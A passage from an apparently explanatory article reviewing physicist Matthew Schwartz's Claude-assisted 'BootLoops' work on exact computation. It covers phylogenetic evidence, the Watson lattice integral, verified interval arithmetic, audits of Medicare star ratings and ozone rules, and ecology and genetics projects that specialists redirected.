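Phylogeneticists have estimated these evidences by Monte Carlo for about thirty years. Averaging over randomly chosen branch lengths works poorly for a long alignment, because almost all of them fit very badly and a few good ones dominate the average. Methods such as stepping-stone sampling avoid this problem by moving in stages from the prior towards branch lengths that fit the data. The resulting estimate is still noisy, and its error bar is also estimated. Schwartz cites a paper titled *19 dubious ways to compute the marginal likelihood of a phylogenetic tree topology*.

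The 2015 RevBayes tutorial told users that exact solutions "are not known for phylogenetic models", so they had to use approximations. Sampling became so standard that people began to confuse it with the statistics itself. *Bayesian phylogenetic inference without sampling trees*, a 2019 post from a research group at the Fred Hutch cancer centre in Seattle, quotes three well-regarded introductions that describe Bayesian phylogenetics as something done by Monte Carlo sampling.

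Schwartz wrote the two companion papers on trees with Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis. Lewis is a particularly good collaborator for this because he also co-wrote a 2011 paper on improving the Monte Carlo estimates. Schwartz leaves the findings to the companion papers, and doesn't report in the BootLoops paper that exact evidence has changed the preferred tree for any real group of species.

The method is also limited to very small trees. JaCK & Jill, the program from this project, handles four species. It returns exact fractions for the Jukes–Cantor model and for Kimura's, which lets some substitutions be more common than others. For richer models it gives a range that provably contains the answer. The exact method extends to five species, with fifteen possible trees and seven branch lengths, but the amount of computation rises steeply. In an alignment of 1,000 columns, each of the five $x$'s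 can appear with any power from 0 to 1,000, so the polynomial for four species can have up to about $10^{15}$ terms, compared with about $10^{21}$ for five species. Biologists often want trees of dozens or hundreds of species, and ten species already have about two million possible trees.

### Mixtures, disputed texts and bursts of gene activity

A mixture model treats data as coming from several populations when nobody knows which population each observation came from. Suppose two people each toss a coin ten times, and one gets eight heads while the other gets two. If both coins have the same unknown bias, the evidence is 1/3,879,876. Now suppose instead that there are two kinds of coin, each with its own unknown bias, and each person is equally likely to have either kind. The evidence is an average over the possible assignments. With probability 1/2 both people have the same kind, which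 gives 1/3,879,876 again, and with probability 1/2 they have different kinds, which gives $(1/495)^2$. The average is about 8.4 times the evidence for a single kind of coin.

The number of possible assignments grows from four for two people to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, for 100 people, so statisticians treated such evidences as intractable for decades. But people with the same result are interchangeable, which reduces the number of cases. If the 100 people produced only five different numbers of heads, with twenty people at each number, the calculation only needs to track how many in each group have the first kind of coin. That leaves $21^5$ cases, or about four million. Mixalot, the BootLoops program for mixtures, uses the algebraic statisticians' method to compute such evidences as finite sums. Schwartz and Subhabrata Sen describe the work in a companion paper whose title includes the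 phrase "from two components to infinity".

Authorship is one application. Function words such as "the" and "upon" help identify writers because their frequency depends little on the topic. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) describes the classic case, in which Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 function words in 1963 to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve disputed *Federalist Papers*. In his companion paper on the *Federalist Papers*, Shakespeare and the Bible, Schwartz instead allows a text to have several authors and computes the evidence for each way of dividing it among them.

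An exact calculation can't correct a wrong model. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) counts the Greek conjunction τε ("and") in two books of about the same length that are traditionally attributed to one author. The word appears nine times in Luke's 19,482 words and 151 times in the 18,450 words of Acts. Suppose that each author uses it at a fixed rate, with every rate equally likely beforehand. The coin formula then gives a Bayes factor of roughly $10^{32}$ in favour of two different rates. This simple calculation, which is not Schwartz's, is exact, but it shows only that the rates differ, not that two people wrote the books. One writer can use a word at different rates in different books because of the subject, the sources or the passing years. The inference to different authors depends entirely on the assumption that each author has a fixed rate, so even a 50% error in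 the Bayes factor would make no difference.

Gene bursting involves another kind of numerical error. Many genes produce RNA in short bursts separated by long silences, and biologists estimate the rate and size of the bursts from the number of RNA molecules in each cell. The likelihood is a product of hundreds of factors, so small rounding errors can build up. Schwartz and Martin Hemberg calculate it with a guaranteed bound on the error. The BootLoops paper doesn't state how large the errors in the standard software are, so it gives no reason to think published burst rates are wrong.

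### Whether sampling noise was the obstacle

An exact Bayes factor probably isn't necessary for most questions about evolutionary trees. A Monte Carlo estimate that is off by 10% might put the coin's Bayes factor of 2.1 at 1.9 or 2.3, and all three values are weak evidence. A 10% error matters even less when the factor is in the thousands. Researchers can also reduce sampling noise by running the computer for longer.

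The data often matter more. *A taxon-rich and genome-scale phylogeny of Opisthokonta* (Li, 2024) covers the group that contains animals, fungi and their single-celled relatives. Analyses of the same set of genes agreed on 97 to 98% of branches, but agreement fell to 87 to 91% when the sets came from different methods of deciding which genes correspond across species. Some of the most disputed relationships also seem to be unstable because the genes contain little information about them. Li's comparison doesn't isolate sampling noise, but it shows that the choice of gene set can affect the tree several times more than differences between analyses of the same genes. That choice is made before tree-building starts, so an exact calculation would still depend on it.

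Other researchers worry about how realistic the models are. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) argues that conventional methods can't be used under realistic models of evolution, and proposes learning from simulated data instead. This approach gains realism but gives more approximate answers, whereas Schwartz uses a simpler model to get an exact one. For most biologists, the more realistic approach looks more attractive.

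Exact evidence is easier to justify as a test of the approximate methods. A sampler can pass the usual checks and still miss a whole region of good solutions, and its error bar won't reveal the problem. For four species, JaCK & Jill gives the exact answer to compare it with. High-precision numerical integration could provide much of the same check, since there are only five unknowns, and Schwartz already uses it that way. But when two programs disagree, the exact fraction leaves no doubt about which is wrong. A sampler that fails on four species shouldn't be trusted with forty, although one that passes may still fail on the larger tree.

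## Proofs, complete searches and guaranteed error bounds

The formulas for Feynman integrals depend on numerical agreement, which is not proof. BootLoops also has tools that produce proofs, or numbers with a proven limit on their error. These tools produced the exact fractions for evolutionary trees and the answer to the old random-walk problem.

### A formula that doesn't exist

Imagine a particle hopping between the points of an endless cubic grid. At each step it picks one of the three axes, with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, and moves one place forwards or backwards with equal chance. Let $p_n$ be the probability that it is back where it started after $n$ steps. One integral contains all these probabilities:

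$$\sum_{n=0}^\infty\frac{p_n}{w^{n+1}}=W(w)=\int_{[0,\pi]^3}\frac{1}{w-(a\cos x+b\cos y+c\cos z)}\;\frac{dx\,dy\,dz}{\pi^3}.$$

At $w=1$ it gives the average number of times the particle is at its starting point, including the start. In 1939 G. N. Watson found an exact formula for this average when the three probabilities are equal. In that case the average is 1.5164, so the particle has about a 34% chance of ever coming back.

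Watson's formula uses complete elliptic integrals, standard functions that also give the perimeter of an ellipse. Mathematicians later found formulas for cases where two of the three probabilities are equal, each using a product of two such functions. Nobody knew whether a formula of this kind existed when all three probabilities differ (the anisotropic case). Schwartz reports a proof, from work with Noam Elkies and Thomas Grimm, that no such formula exists.

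The proof compares the orders of differential equations. The exponential $Ce^{kx}$ satisfies a first-order equation, $y'=ky$. The sine satisfies the second-order equation $y''=-y$ but no first-order linear equation with polynomial coefficients, so no choice of $C$ and $k$ makes the exponential equal to the sine. A complete elliptic integral satisfies an equation of order two, which has two independent solutions. Multiplying solutions of two such equations gives $2\times2=4$ combinations, so a product of two complete elliptic integrals satisfies an equation of order four. The program Annihilator found an equation of order five for $W$ and proved that $W$ satisfies no equation of lower order, so $W$ can't be a product of two complete elliptic integrals.

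Counting orders doesn't exclude some formulas, such as a sum of two products, which could need an equation of order eight. The proof therefore shows that, for general probabilities, the order-five equation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't break up into equations of lower order. Its symmetries form the full group SO(5), which excludes every formula made from solutions of second-order equations.

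The theorem doesn't rule out formulas in less familiar functions, such as solutions of fourth-order equations, or formulas at special values, such as the one Schwartz has for a specially constructed set of probabilities. It mainly saves mathematicians from looking for a formula that doesn't exist. It doesn't affect anyone who only needs a number, since a computer can already evaluate $W$ to any number of digits.

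Part of the proof is easy to check without Claude. Annihilator first guessed the order-five equation from the coefficients of the series, and then proved it by a method called creative telescoping. The same method works for a particle that moves only along a line, an easier case that isn't in Schwartz's paper. The integrand is then $f=1/(w-\cos\theta)$, and differentiation confirms that

$$(w^2-1)\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}+wf=-\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\sin\theta}{w-\cos\theta}\right).$$

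Integrating both sides from 0 to $\pi$ gives zero on the right, because $\sin\theta$ vanishes at both ends, so the integral $W_1$ satisfies $(w^2-1)W_1'+wW_1=0$. Finding the expression in the brackets can be hard, but checking it takes only calculus. The expression for the cubic grid is much longer, but any computer algebra program can check it the same way.

However, this check only establishes that $W$ satisfies the order-five equation. The impossibility also depends on the symmetry group and on there being no shorter equation, and differentiating the identity confirms neither. To check those steps, mathematicians will need the full argument, but outsiders have seen only an outline of the proof. Schwartz listed the full paper, *The anisotropic Watson integral*, as in preparation on 1 October, and no public version is known as of early December 2026.

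*Lattice Green's function of the hyperkagome lattice* (2026) derives a formula in modular functions for a walk on a different grid, because the equation for that walk does reduce to one of order two. *Elliptic master integrals and the one-loop cosmological wavefunction* (2026) studies another equation of order five, for an integral from cosmology, and concludes that the equation's solutions aren't simply products of elliptic ones.

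### Complete lists and planted answers

A search program can miss solutions, so Schwartz counts a list as complete only if it satisfies an identity that a partial list can't. Carl Ludwig Siegel published such an identity in 1935 for lattices, which are regular grids of points in any number of dimensions. Each lattice gets a weight of one divided by the number of its symmetries that keep a chosen point fixed. Siegel's formula gives the total weight of all the lattices of a given arithmetic type before they are found.

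A small example in two dimensions has two lattices, in which the squared distance from the origin to the point $(x,y)$ is

$$x^2+xy+6y^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad 2x^2+xy+3y^2.$$

The first has four symmetries and the second has two, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/2. These add up to 3/4, which is Siegel's total for this type, so a third lattice can't exist. A program that found only the first would be 1/2 short. Because every weight is positive, missing a lattice leaves the total too low, unless the program also counts a lattice twice or miscounts symmetries. Where a second search method exists, Schwartz requires the two lists to match.

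He applies this to string theory, which requires extra dimensions too small to see. Fields called fluxes run through these dimensions, and the possible fluxes form a lattice. Each point in the lattice is a candidate vacuum, a possible universe with its own particles and forces. Physicists often study these vacua statistically. *Data analysis of millions of Type IIB flux vacua* (2026) treats them as a dataset for machine learning and mentions other work that uses generative AI to produce samples.

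A sample of millions can show what is typical, but it can't prove that something never happens. Physicists need the full list of allowed fluxes, for example, to tell whether any of them fixes all the sizes and shapes of the extra dimensions, which would otherwise be free to vary. Terrier, the BootLoops program for this search, can list the fluxes in exact arithmetic. The guarantee covers only the kind of extra dimensions the physicist chose at the start, and it can't show that string theory describes the real world. Schwartz leaves the answers for particular cases to a companion paper.

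Even a search that has been proven complete can miss solutions if the program has a bug. Mathematicians have faced this problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. To guard against bugs, Schwartz plants known solutions of the same kind and size as the real ones among the cases.

Planted solutions catch some bugs more reliably than others. A program that skips a tenth of the cases at random has about a 12% chance of finding all the planted solutions if there are 20, and about a 0.5% chance if there are 50. A bug that affects only one rare kind of case is harder to catch, because the planted solutions have to include that kind. Claude wrote most of the programs, so whoever chooses the planted solutions should ideally work independently of it.

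### The Voynich manuscript

Planted answers matter even more when nobody knows what a correct solution would look like. The Voynich manuscript has 240 pages and about 38,000 words in an unknown script. Carbon dating puts its parchment in the early 1400s, according to Ancient Herald's *Medieval Voynich manuscript pages bound out of order* (2026). Schwartz turns a proposed reading into a probability model, fits the model to some of the pages and tests it on the rest. If the model fails, he rejects the reading only if the same test can detect real text in a similar disguise, because a test that can't recognise disguised Latin can't rule it out in the manuscript.

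Schwartz groups this work with complete searches, but the guarantee is much weaker than Siegel's. There is no finite list of possible readings, so rejecting a hundred doesn't rule out the rest. Each rejection is also a statistical judgement that depends on how well the plants imitate a medieval author.

The companion paper is called *How the Voynich Manuscript was written*, but in the BootLoops paper Schwartz describes only the test, without announcing a translation or saying which explanation he favours. As of early December 2026, no Voynich specialist is known to have responded publicly to his work.

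Researchers have made similar claims before. In *How the Voynich Manuscript was created* (2014), Timm concluded that patterns among similarly spelled words revealed how the text was generated. *A Generative Grammar Underlying the Voynich Manuscript, the Pastiche Hypothesis* (2026) still described the manuscript's letters, content and author as unknown.

A study published on 19 October, after Schwartz's paper, may complicate his test. Lisa Fagin Davis of the Medieval Academy of America and Colin Layfield of the University of Malta argued that someone who couldn't read the manuscript had bound its pages in the wrong order. Lee (2026), in *No Wonder We Can't Read the Voynich Manuscript*, reported that research relying on the current order now needs another look. Wrong page order wouldn't affect a model of the words within each page, but a model that carries information from page to page could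 fail if the next page is the wrong one. According to Anderson (2026), in *This Mysterious Medieval Manuscript Has Stumped Scholars for Well Over a Century*, several scribes probably wrote the book, and their pages alternate irregularly. A model fitted mostly to one scribe's pages might therefore do badly on another's even if the reading is right.

### Numbers with a proven error

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and rounds off the rest. Usually that is plenty. Schwartz shows how badly it can go wrong with a standard example, Muller's recurrence, in which each number depends on the previous two:

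$$x_{n+1}=111-\frac{1130}{x_n}+\frac{3000}{x_nx_{n-1}},\qquad x_0=2,\quad x_1=-4.$$

The next values are 18.5, 9.38 and 7.80, and the sequence approaches 6. The exact value of $x_{100}$ is about 6.000000016, but a computer using ordinary arithmetic returns 100.

The reason is visible in the general solution, which for starting values very close to these has the form

$$x_n=\frac{4\cdot5^{n+1}-3\cdot6^{n+1}+\delta\cdot100^{n+1}}{4\cdot5^n-3\cdot6^n+\delta\cdot100^n}.$$

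With the exact starting values, $\delta=0$ and the powers of 6 eventually dominate, so the ratio approaches 6. Rounding acts like a tiny nonzero $\delta$, which brings in powers of 100. These grow about 17 times faster per step than the powers of 6. If the error starts in the sixteenth digit, the two terms are about the same size after roughly 13 steps, and from then on the ratio approaches 100. Keeping the error small for a hundred steps takes more than 120 digits.

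Calculations with 16 and 50 digits both give exactly 100 here, so the usual check of repeating a calculation with more digits to see whether the answer changes would be misleading.

Ball arithmetic avoids this by giving every number a radius that is guaranteed to cover the error. For example, $(2\pm0.1)\times(3\pm0.1)$ gives $6\pm0.51$, which contains every possible product. In Muller's recurrence, the radii grow until a divisor could be zero, and the radius of the result becomes infinite. The program Baller then starts again with more digits. To get 16 digits of $x_{100}$, it increased its working precision from 30 to 240 digits and returned 6.0000000160995649. If it can't reach the requested accuracy, it returns no answer and reports which test failed.

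The guaranteed error bound is often much larger than the actual error. With 50 digits, $x_{30}$ is correct to 14 decimal places, but the proven bound is about $3\times10^{-6}$. In other calculations the balls become too wide to use, typically when the same uncertain number appears many times. For example, if $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the product $(1+x)(1-x)=1-x^2$ lies between 0.99 and 1. Ball arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated numbers between 0.9 and 1.1, so it gives a range of 0.81 to 1.21. If a hundred such pairs are multiplied together, the true product lies between about 0.37 and 1, but the calculated range runs from less than a billionth to almost 200 million.

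Statistical likelihoods often have this structure, with hundreds of factors that all depend on one rate. In one likelihood from Schwartz's project on language data, the calculated range was $10^{22}$ wide, although the true sensitivity to the rate was only a few hundred. The remedy is a Taylor form, in which the program keeps each factor as a polynomial in $x$ plus a proven bound on the remainder. When it multiplies $1+x$ by $1-x$, the terms $+x$ and $-x$ cancel before it inserts the range of $x$. Schwartz and Claude made this into a routine called ERAS and reused it in the work on mixtures and population genetics.

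Bounds can prove that two numbers differ, because their balls don't overlap. They can't prove that two numbers are equal, since overlapping balls could always conceal a small difference. But they can prove that an equation has a solution. To test whether $x^2=2$ has a solution between 1 and 2, start from the midpoint, 1.5, and apply Newton's method with every slope that $x^2-2$ has in that range:

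$$1.5-\frac{1.5^2-2}{[2,4]}=[1.375,\;1.4375].$$

The result lies entirely inside the original range, which proves that the range contains exactly one solution. The Krawczyk test, a version for several equations, can do the same for a candidate string vacuum. Schwartz and David Johnston use the test on a simple model of oxygen in the early atmosphere. It can prove that the model has an equilibrium, but geologists have to determine whether the Earth behaved like the model.

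### Recalculating published numbers

The same arithmetic can check published numbers. Schwartz sorts the results of these audits into four classes: others can reproduce the number from the published inputs, they can reproduce it only by adopting a convention the publication didn't state, the inputs don't determine it, or there is no way to examine it. The largest audit, of economics papers, consists mostly of rerunning other people's code, while the audits of Medicare's star ratings and the US ozone standard test numbers that follow from an official rule. Schwartz explains these methods in the BootLoops paper and leaves the findings to companion papers, so he doesn't show there how many ratings or monitoring sites would change.

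The government paid private Medicare plans more than $11.8 billion in quality bonuses tied to their star ratings in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Do MA Star Ratings incentivize consistent quality performance?*, and plans need at least four stars to be sure of the benefits. The best cut points, or boundaries between star bands, minimize the sum of squared differences between each score and its band's average.

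A common shortcut called k-means can miss the best cut points. It repeatedly moves each score to the band with the nearest average. Suppose six scores of 60, 61, 70, 71, 80 and 81 have to go into three bands. The best bands are 60 and 61, 70 and 71, and 80 and 81, which give a total squared distance from the band averages of 1.5. If k-means starts with 60 alone, 61 alone and the other four together, no score moves, because even 70 is closer to its own band's average of 75.5 than to 61. K-means therefore stops with a total of 101.

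Comparing every possible set of cut points would find the best one, but 500 different scores can be split into five bands in about 2.6 billion ways. A method Walter Fisher published in 1958 first finds the best way to divide the lowest few scores, then reuses those answers for longer and longer lists. It covers every possibility without trying each one separately, so its result is provably the best.

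The title of Schwartz's companion paper, *Stars misaligned*, implies that some official cut points aren't the best ones. Medicare could still have followed its own rules. For newer measures of plan quality, the regulation on FindLaw prescribes hierarchical clustering with mean resampling. This procedure merges similar scores into groups, repeats this ten times with a different tenth of the scores left out each time, and averages the resulting cut points. That average need not match Fisher's optimum exactly.

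Exact cut points might not be an improvement, because they could make the ratings more volatile. Resampling is meant to stop a few unusual scores from moving the cut points, and the ratings are already unstable. In a study covered by TechTarget, about three quarters of the 552 plan contracts had four or more stars at least once in eight years, but few kept that rating. The researchers questioned whether such volatile ratings reward real quality.

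Complaints about the arithmetic aren't new. *cms star ratings*, an undated web page about Medicare's separate ratings for hospitals, pointed out that the official software ran its clustering for only one round, so the result depended on the order of the data. When Medicare later reviewed the ratings scheme and asked for comments, the same critic made the more basic objection in *cms star reply* that clustering is the wrong way to divide hospital scores, because they form a smooth spread with no natural gaps. Fisher's method would fix only the first problem. It also wouldn't help with the finding in *properties of the overall hospital star ratings and consumer choice* that hospitals' stars, under an older method, didn't predict their quality scores for patients' particular conditions.

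The ozone standard is simpler because the law specifies the arithmetic. The limit for outdoor air is 70 parts per billion. Officials compare it with a three-year average, dropping any digits after the decimal point instead of rounding. Yearly figures of 70, 71 and 71 average 70.67, which becomes 70 and meets the standard, whereas rounding to 71 would fail it.

Earlier steps drop digits too. If the yearly figures were really 70.9, 71.9 and 71.9, they would enter the calculation as 70, 71 and 71, and a site with a true average of almost 71.6 would still pass. Dropping digits can only lower the figure, so every such step favours passing. Schwartz recalculates every step from the public monitoring data to see where dropped digits decide whether a site passes. He can establish what the rule implies for a given site, but exact arithmetic doesn't make the monitors more accurate. Whether the rule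 should favour passing, and whether 70 is low enough to protect people's lungs, are questions for regulators and doctors.

Clinical trials are a stronger case for exact calculation. Designers need to know a trial's type I error rate, which is the chance of concluding that a useless drug works, and its power, which is the chance of detecting the effect of a drug that does work. Even *adabay* (2026), a new software package for trials that can stop early, calculates only some probabilities by formula and estimates these two by simulating whole trials.

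For a simple design, the exact answer takes a few lines. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment. Researchers treat five patients and declare success if all five recover. Otherwise they treat five more and declare success if at least nine of the ten have recovered. With a useless drug, the first route has a probability of 1/32. The second requires exactly one failure, and it must be among the first five patients, which happens in 5 of the 1,024 possible sequences. The type I error rate is therefore

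$$\frac{32}{1024}+\frac{5}{1024}=\frac{37}{1024}\approx3.6\%.$$

A simulation of 2,000 trials would typically miss a design's true rate by about 0.4 percentage points. If the limit is 5% and the true rate is 5.3%, it will put the design below the limit more than a quarter of the time. Designers could reduce the typical error to 0.05 points by simulating 200,000 trials, which is often practical. The exact method is most useful when a regulator wants a guarantee, or when someone could try many designs and pick one that passed by luck.

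Both methods assume, for instance, that half of untreated patients recover and that one patient's recovery doesn't affect another's. If 60% of untreated patients actually recover, the type I error rate of this small design is about 10%, far more than any simulation error would add.

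## Ecology and genetics results redirected by experts

Schwartz, a physicist, couldn't judge Claude's announced breakthroughs in fields such as ecology as he could in his own, so he took them to specialists. According to DeepTech深科技, the specialists almost always said that they could find no technical fault in the work but that the result wasn't interesting.

Claude's choice of problems was probably part of the reason. Zinner reports that it favoured old, highly cited debates. A language model can easily find a famous question because so many papers mention it, but papers can keep citing a debate long after most specialists have made up their minds. Specialists later redirected two projects that had begun with older work of this kind, an ecological theory from 2001 and a genetic model from 1992.

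### Neutral theory and the forest on Barro Colorado Island

*Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest* (Zgaga, Villegas and colleagues, 2026) uses eight censuses, taken from 1982 to 2015, of the trees in a 50-hectare plot on Barro Colorado Island in the Panama Canal. The forest's puzzling diversity inspired the ecologist Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory of 2001 (Quanta Magazine, *The Key to Species Diversity May Be in Their Similarities*, 2023). The theory ignores every difference between species, so all trees have the same chance of dying and of leaving offspring. When one dies, the offspring of a random local tree or an immigrant from the surrounding region takes its place. New species occasionally arise in the region, and chance determines which become common.

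In 2005 Rampal Etienne derived a formula for the probability of finding a particular list of species counts in a plot. With only two trees, it is simple. Tracing their ancestry back, either both descend from the same immigrant, and belong to the same species, or they descend from two different immigrants, which may or may not do so. This gives

$$P(\text{same species})=\frac{1}{1+\mu}+\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\theta},$$

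where $\mu$ increases with immigration and $\theta$ with the supply of new species in the region. If $\mu=4$ and $\theta=9$, the probability is 28%, compared with 10% for two trees chosen at random from the whole region. For a full plot, the formula adds up the cases for every possible number of immigrant ancestors, from one per species to one per tree. With 20,000 trees, some of the numbers in it have tens of thousands of digits.

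Claude did the calculation, applied it to the Barro Colorado data, and found that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows.

The theory sets a speed limit because luck alone changes a large population slowly. Take an invented plot in which 2,000 of 20,000 trees die and are replaced between two censuses. A species with a share $p$ of the trees is equally likely to gain or lose one each time, so after $D$ deaths its typical change is

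$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)D}.$$

A species with 400 trees has $p=0.02$ and would typically gain or lose about nine trees by luck. If species of that size regularly changed by 40, luck alone could not explain it. There would have to be another cause, such as a drought that kills one species more often than another.

In this example, 40 is about 4.5 times the typical change, but a rate of change can also mean the variance, which is the square of the typical change. If the factor of 4.5 applies to the variance, the typical change is only about 2.1 times too large. Neither Zinner nor DeepTech深科技 specifies which measure Schwartz used. Change by luck alone would be too slow under either measure, but the discrepancy is smaller if he used the variance.

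### What had been unsolved for twenty years

DeepTech深科技 writes that for twenty years nobody could solve Etienne's equation for real data on a large scale, which could easily give the false impression that neutral theory went untested all that time. Zinner more carefully reports Schwartz's claim as being about solving the equation "at scale" and adds that ecologists had other ways to test the theory. Schwartz's claim in the BootLoops paper is narrower still. He writes that the probability obeys an exact recurrence, a rule for building it up step by step from smaller counts, but that ecologists usually approximate it by Monte Carlo.

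Ecologists have also had free software for fitting Etienne's formula to individual plots since the 2000s, and they had already used neutral theory to describe this forest. In *What's really happening on the Barro Colorado Island 50 ha forest plot?*, Alroy lists the zero-sum multinomial, the distribution of species counts that follows from the theory, among the models that ecologists had applied there. Claude therefore added an exact calculation on a scale where others had approximated.

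The factor of 4.5 also can't be derived from the 2005 formula alone, because that formula gives only the probability of the counts in a single census, not a speed. To calculate a speed, Schwartz and Claude had to account for how often trees die and compare successive censuses.

That comparison matters because a single census is a weak test of neutral theory. Many processes can produce the same pattern of a few common species and many rare ones, so the theory can match the pattern even if its account of the forest is wrong. Changes over time are harder to match. In forest fragments in central Amazonia, ecologists had already found that neutral theory correctly predicted how fast species disappeared, but the mix of species changed much faster than it predicted.

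### O'Dwyer's shrug and the model that followed

Schwartz took the result to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist at the University of Illinois and an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired the calculation but predicted that it would "be met with a shrug by many ecologists". They already knew that chance alone was too slow to explain how real forests change, and the new result only made that knowledge more precise.

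He then suggested a better use for the same calculation: subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying what remained. The remainder should show the effects of selection, competition and differences between species. Particle physicists similarly subtract the known background from collision data to look for new particles.

Assuming luck and the other causes act independently, luck accounts for about 22% of the variance if the factor of 4.5 refers to the variance, and about 5% if it refers to the typical change. Either way, most of the change needs another explanation, so O'Dwyer's question covers much more of what happens in the forest than Claude's did.

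The subtraction is less clean than in physics, however. Ecologists have to use data from real forests to estimate immigration and the supply of new species, and those estimates can include some of the effects of selection. The remainder will also include counting errors and the effects of weather, which ecologists would have to separate from lasting differences between species.

Schwartz, O'Dwyer and Claude then built a minimal model of the life histories of trees. DeepTech深科技 reports that the model agrees closely with the data and that they are trying to extend it from Panama to other monitored forests. The focus on life histories seems to have been O'Dwyer's choice. He had long wondered why neutral models work so well when they leave out so much. In work that Quanta Magazine covered in 2023, he and his colleagues found that apparent competitors can share an ecosystem if details such as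 their lifespans and numbers of offspring combine in the right way.

The model's value will depend on how well it fits those other forests, since a model designed around the Barro Colorado data should fit that data. Neither published account of the project includes a measure of that fit or a comparison with rival models. One rival is a distribution proposed by Alroy, which predicts species counts in one-hectare pieces of the plot better than the zero-sum multinomial and two other standard models. The counts also suggest that species differ widely in how fast their trees die and are replaced, a difference that a life-history model should capture.

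Zgaga and colleagues, who are not in Schwartz's group, posted a study of the same forest in November. Its title supports O'Dwyer's judgement of what ecologists want to know, because it concerns where and at what scales the forest departs from neutrality, rather than whether it does. Their method needs more sampling units than species, so they followed only the 100 species most abundant in 1995. An exact calculation that can handle rare species could usefully complement it.

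### Rare mutations in 730,000 people

The genetics project began with a model that Stanley Sawyer and Daniel Hartl published in 1992, the Poisson random field. New mutations appear at random in a population of constant size, and each then spreads or dies out independently. If $x$ is the share of chromosomes that carry a mutation, the expected density of mutations at $x$ is

$$f(x)=\nu\,\frac{1-e^{-S(1-x)}}{(1-e^{-S})\,x(1-x)}.$$

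Here $\nu$ is the supply of new mutations, and $S$ is the strength of selection multiplied by the population size. $S$ is positive for helpful mutations and negative for harmful ones. For mutations that neither help nor harm, the formula reduces to $\nu/x$, so rare mutations outnumber common ones.

Selection against harmful mutations makes the curve fall faster. With $S=-100$, the model predicts 91% as many mutations as in the neutral case at a frequency of one in a thousand, 37% at one in a hundred and 0.7% at one in twenty. Biologists can therefore estimate how harmful a class of mutations is from how many of them are rare.

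They only see a sample of chromosomes, so they need to average $f(x)$ over what a sample would show. For two chromosomes, the expected number of mutations that appear on exactly one of them is

$$\nu\int_0^1 2x(1-x)\,\frac{f(x)}{\nu}\,dx=\nu\left(\frac{2}{1-e^{-S}}-\frac{2}{S}\right).$$

Even this small formula can be hard to compute accurately. As $S$ approaches zero, the answer approaches $\nu$, but both terms in the brackets become enormous and almost cancel, so ordinary arithmetic loses digits. Larger samples make the cancellation worse because they bring in higher powers of $1/S$. Under strong selection, the numbers can get too large. For $S=-1000$ the formula contains $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$, and ordinary computer numbers only go up to about $10^{308}$. Rearranging the formula can avoid the simplest failures, but Schwartz writes that ordinary arithmetic still can't give accurate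 results for strong selection and large samples, so he and Claude used exact fractions.

So the "exact solution" overcame an accuracy problem with a model that geneticists had been using for decades. Claude applied it to gnomAD, the largest public database of human genetic variation, which includes the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people. Each person carries two copies of most chromosomes, so a sample can contain nearly 1.5 million copies of a given chromosome.

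Claude was very excited by the result. Schwartz wasn't sure what to make of it and wrote to three biologists before bringing in Michael Desai, a colleague at Harvard. Desai praised the mathematics but thought the question had limited scientific value.

Part of the reason is that geneticists, like the ecologists, already had an approximate answer to the question Claude had answered exactly. *Non-equilibrium theory of the allele frequency spectrum* describes two studies from 2005. Williamson and colleagues used numerical solutions on 301 human genes and found evidence of selection against mutations that change proteins. Bustamante and colleagues examined more than 6,000 places in the genome and found that selection differs in strength between classes of genes.

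Another limitation of the 1992 model is that it assumes a constant population, whereas the human population has grown enormously. Growth leaves an excess of rare mutations, as does selection against harmful ones, and Williamson and colleagues found evidence of both. Anyone who fits the model to human data without a correction will attribute some of the effects of growth to selection, even with exact arithmetic.

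The original project continued despite Desai's reservations, and he and Schwartz wrote a companion paper on the exact solution. In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz suggests using the solution to find where standard programs such as polyDFE, dadi and fastDFE stop being accurate. This seems more useful than another estimate of human selection, because users of these programs have few other ways to discover such errors.

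### Neighbouring mutations and gene conversion

Desai suggested studying pairs of neighbouring mutations on the same chromosome. Suppose two mutations each occur on 10 of 100 chromosomes. If they were unrelated, about one chromosome would carry both. If the same ten chromosomes carry both, the mutations are strongly associated. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium and often measure it by

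$$D=p_{AB}-p_Ap_B,$$

the share of chromosomes with both mutations minus the share expected by chance. In the example, $D=0.10-0.01=0.09$.

Neighbouring mutations tend to stay associated because children inherit long stretches of chromosome together. Recombination, which mixes a parent's two copies of a chromosome, gradually breaks the association. The four-gamete test is a standard way to detect recombination. Two mutations allow four combinations: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. If each mutation happened only once and no recombination took place between them, at most three of the four can exist. *Detection of local recombination and mutation hotspots in bacterial genomes using neural posterior estimation* (2026) applies both association and the four-gamete test to bacteria. It analyses near and distant pairs separately because recombination breaks up distant pairs more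 effectively.

In humans, recombination takes two main forms. In a crossover, the two copies of a chromosome swap everything beyond a certain point. In gene conversion, one copy overwrites a short stretch of the other, typically a few hundred letters of DNA, and leaves both sides as they were. A standard approximation for the chance that one of these events separates two mutations $d$ letters apart in a generation is

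$$rd+2gL\left(1-e^{-d/L}\right),$$

where $r$ is the crossover rate per letter, $g$ the rate at which conversions start and $L$ their average length. With round values close to those for humans, $r=10^{-8}$, $g=2\times10^{-8}$ and $L=300$, gene conversion separates mutations 100 letters apart more than three times as often as crossovers do. At a distance of 100,000 letters, it adds only about 1%.

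Answering the new question required new tools, including what DeepTech深科技 calls inequality certificates, which come from computer-assisted proofs in pure mathematics. A certificate is algebra that makes an inequality easy to check. For example, writing $x^2-2x+2$ as $(x-1)^2+1$ shows that it is always positive. With these tools, Claude analysed 5.7 billion pairs of neighbouring mutations in the genomes of 113 Gambians from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of DNA from around the world. Gene conversion explained about 95% of the departures from the standard model of ancestry.

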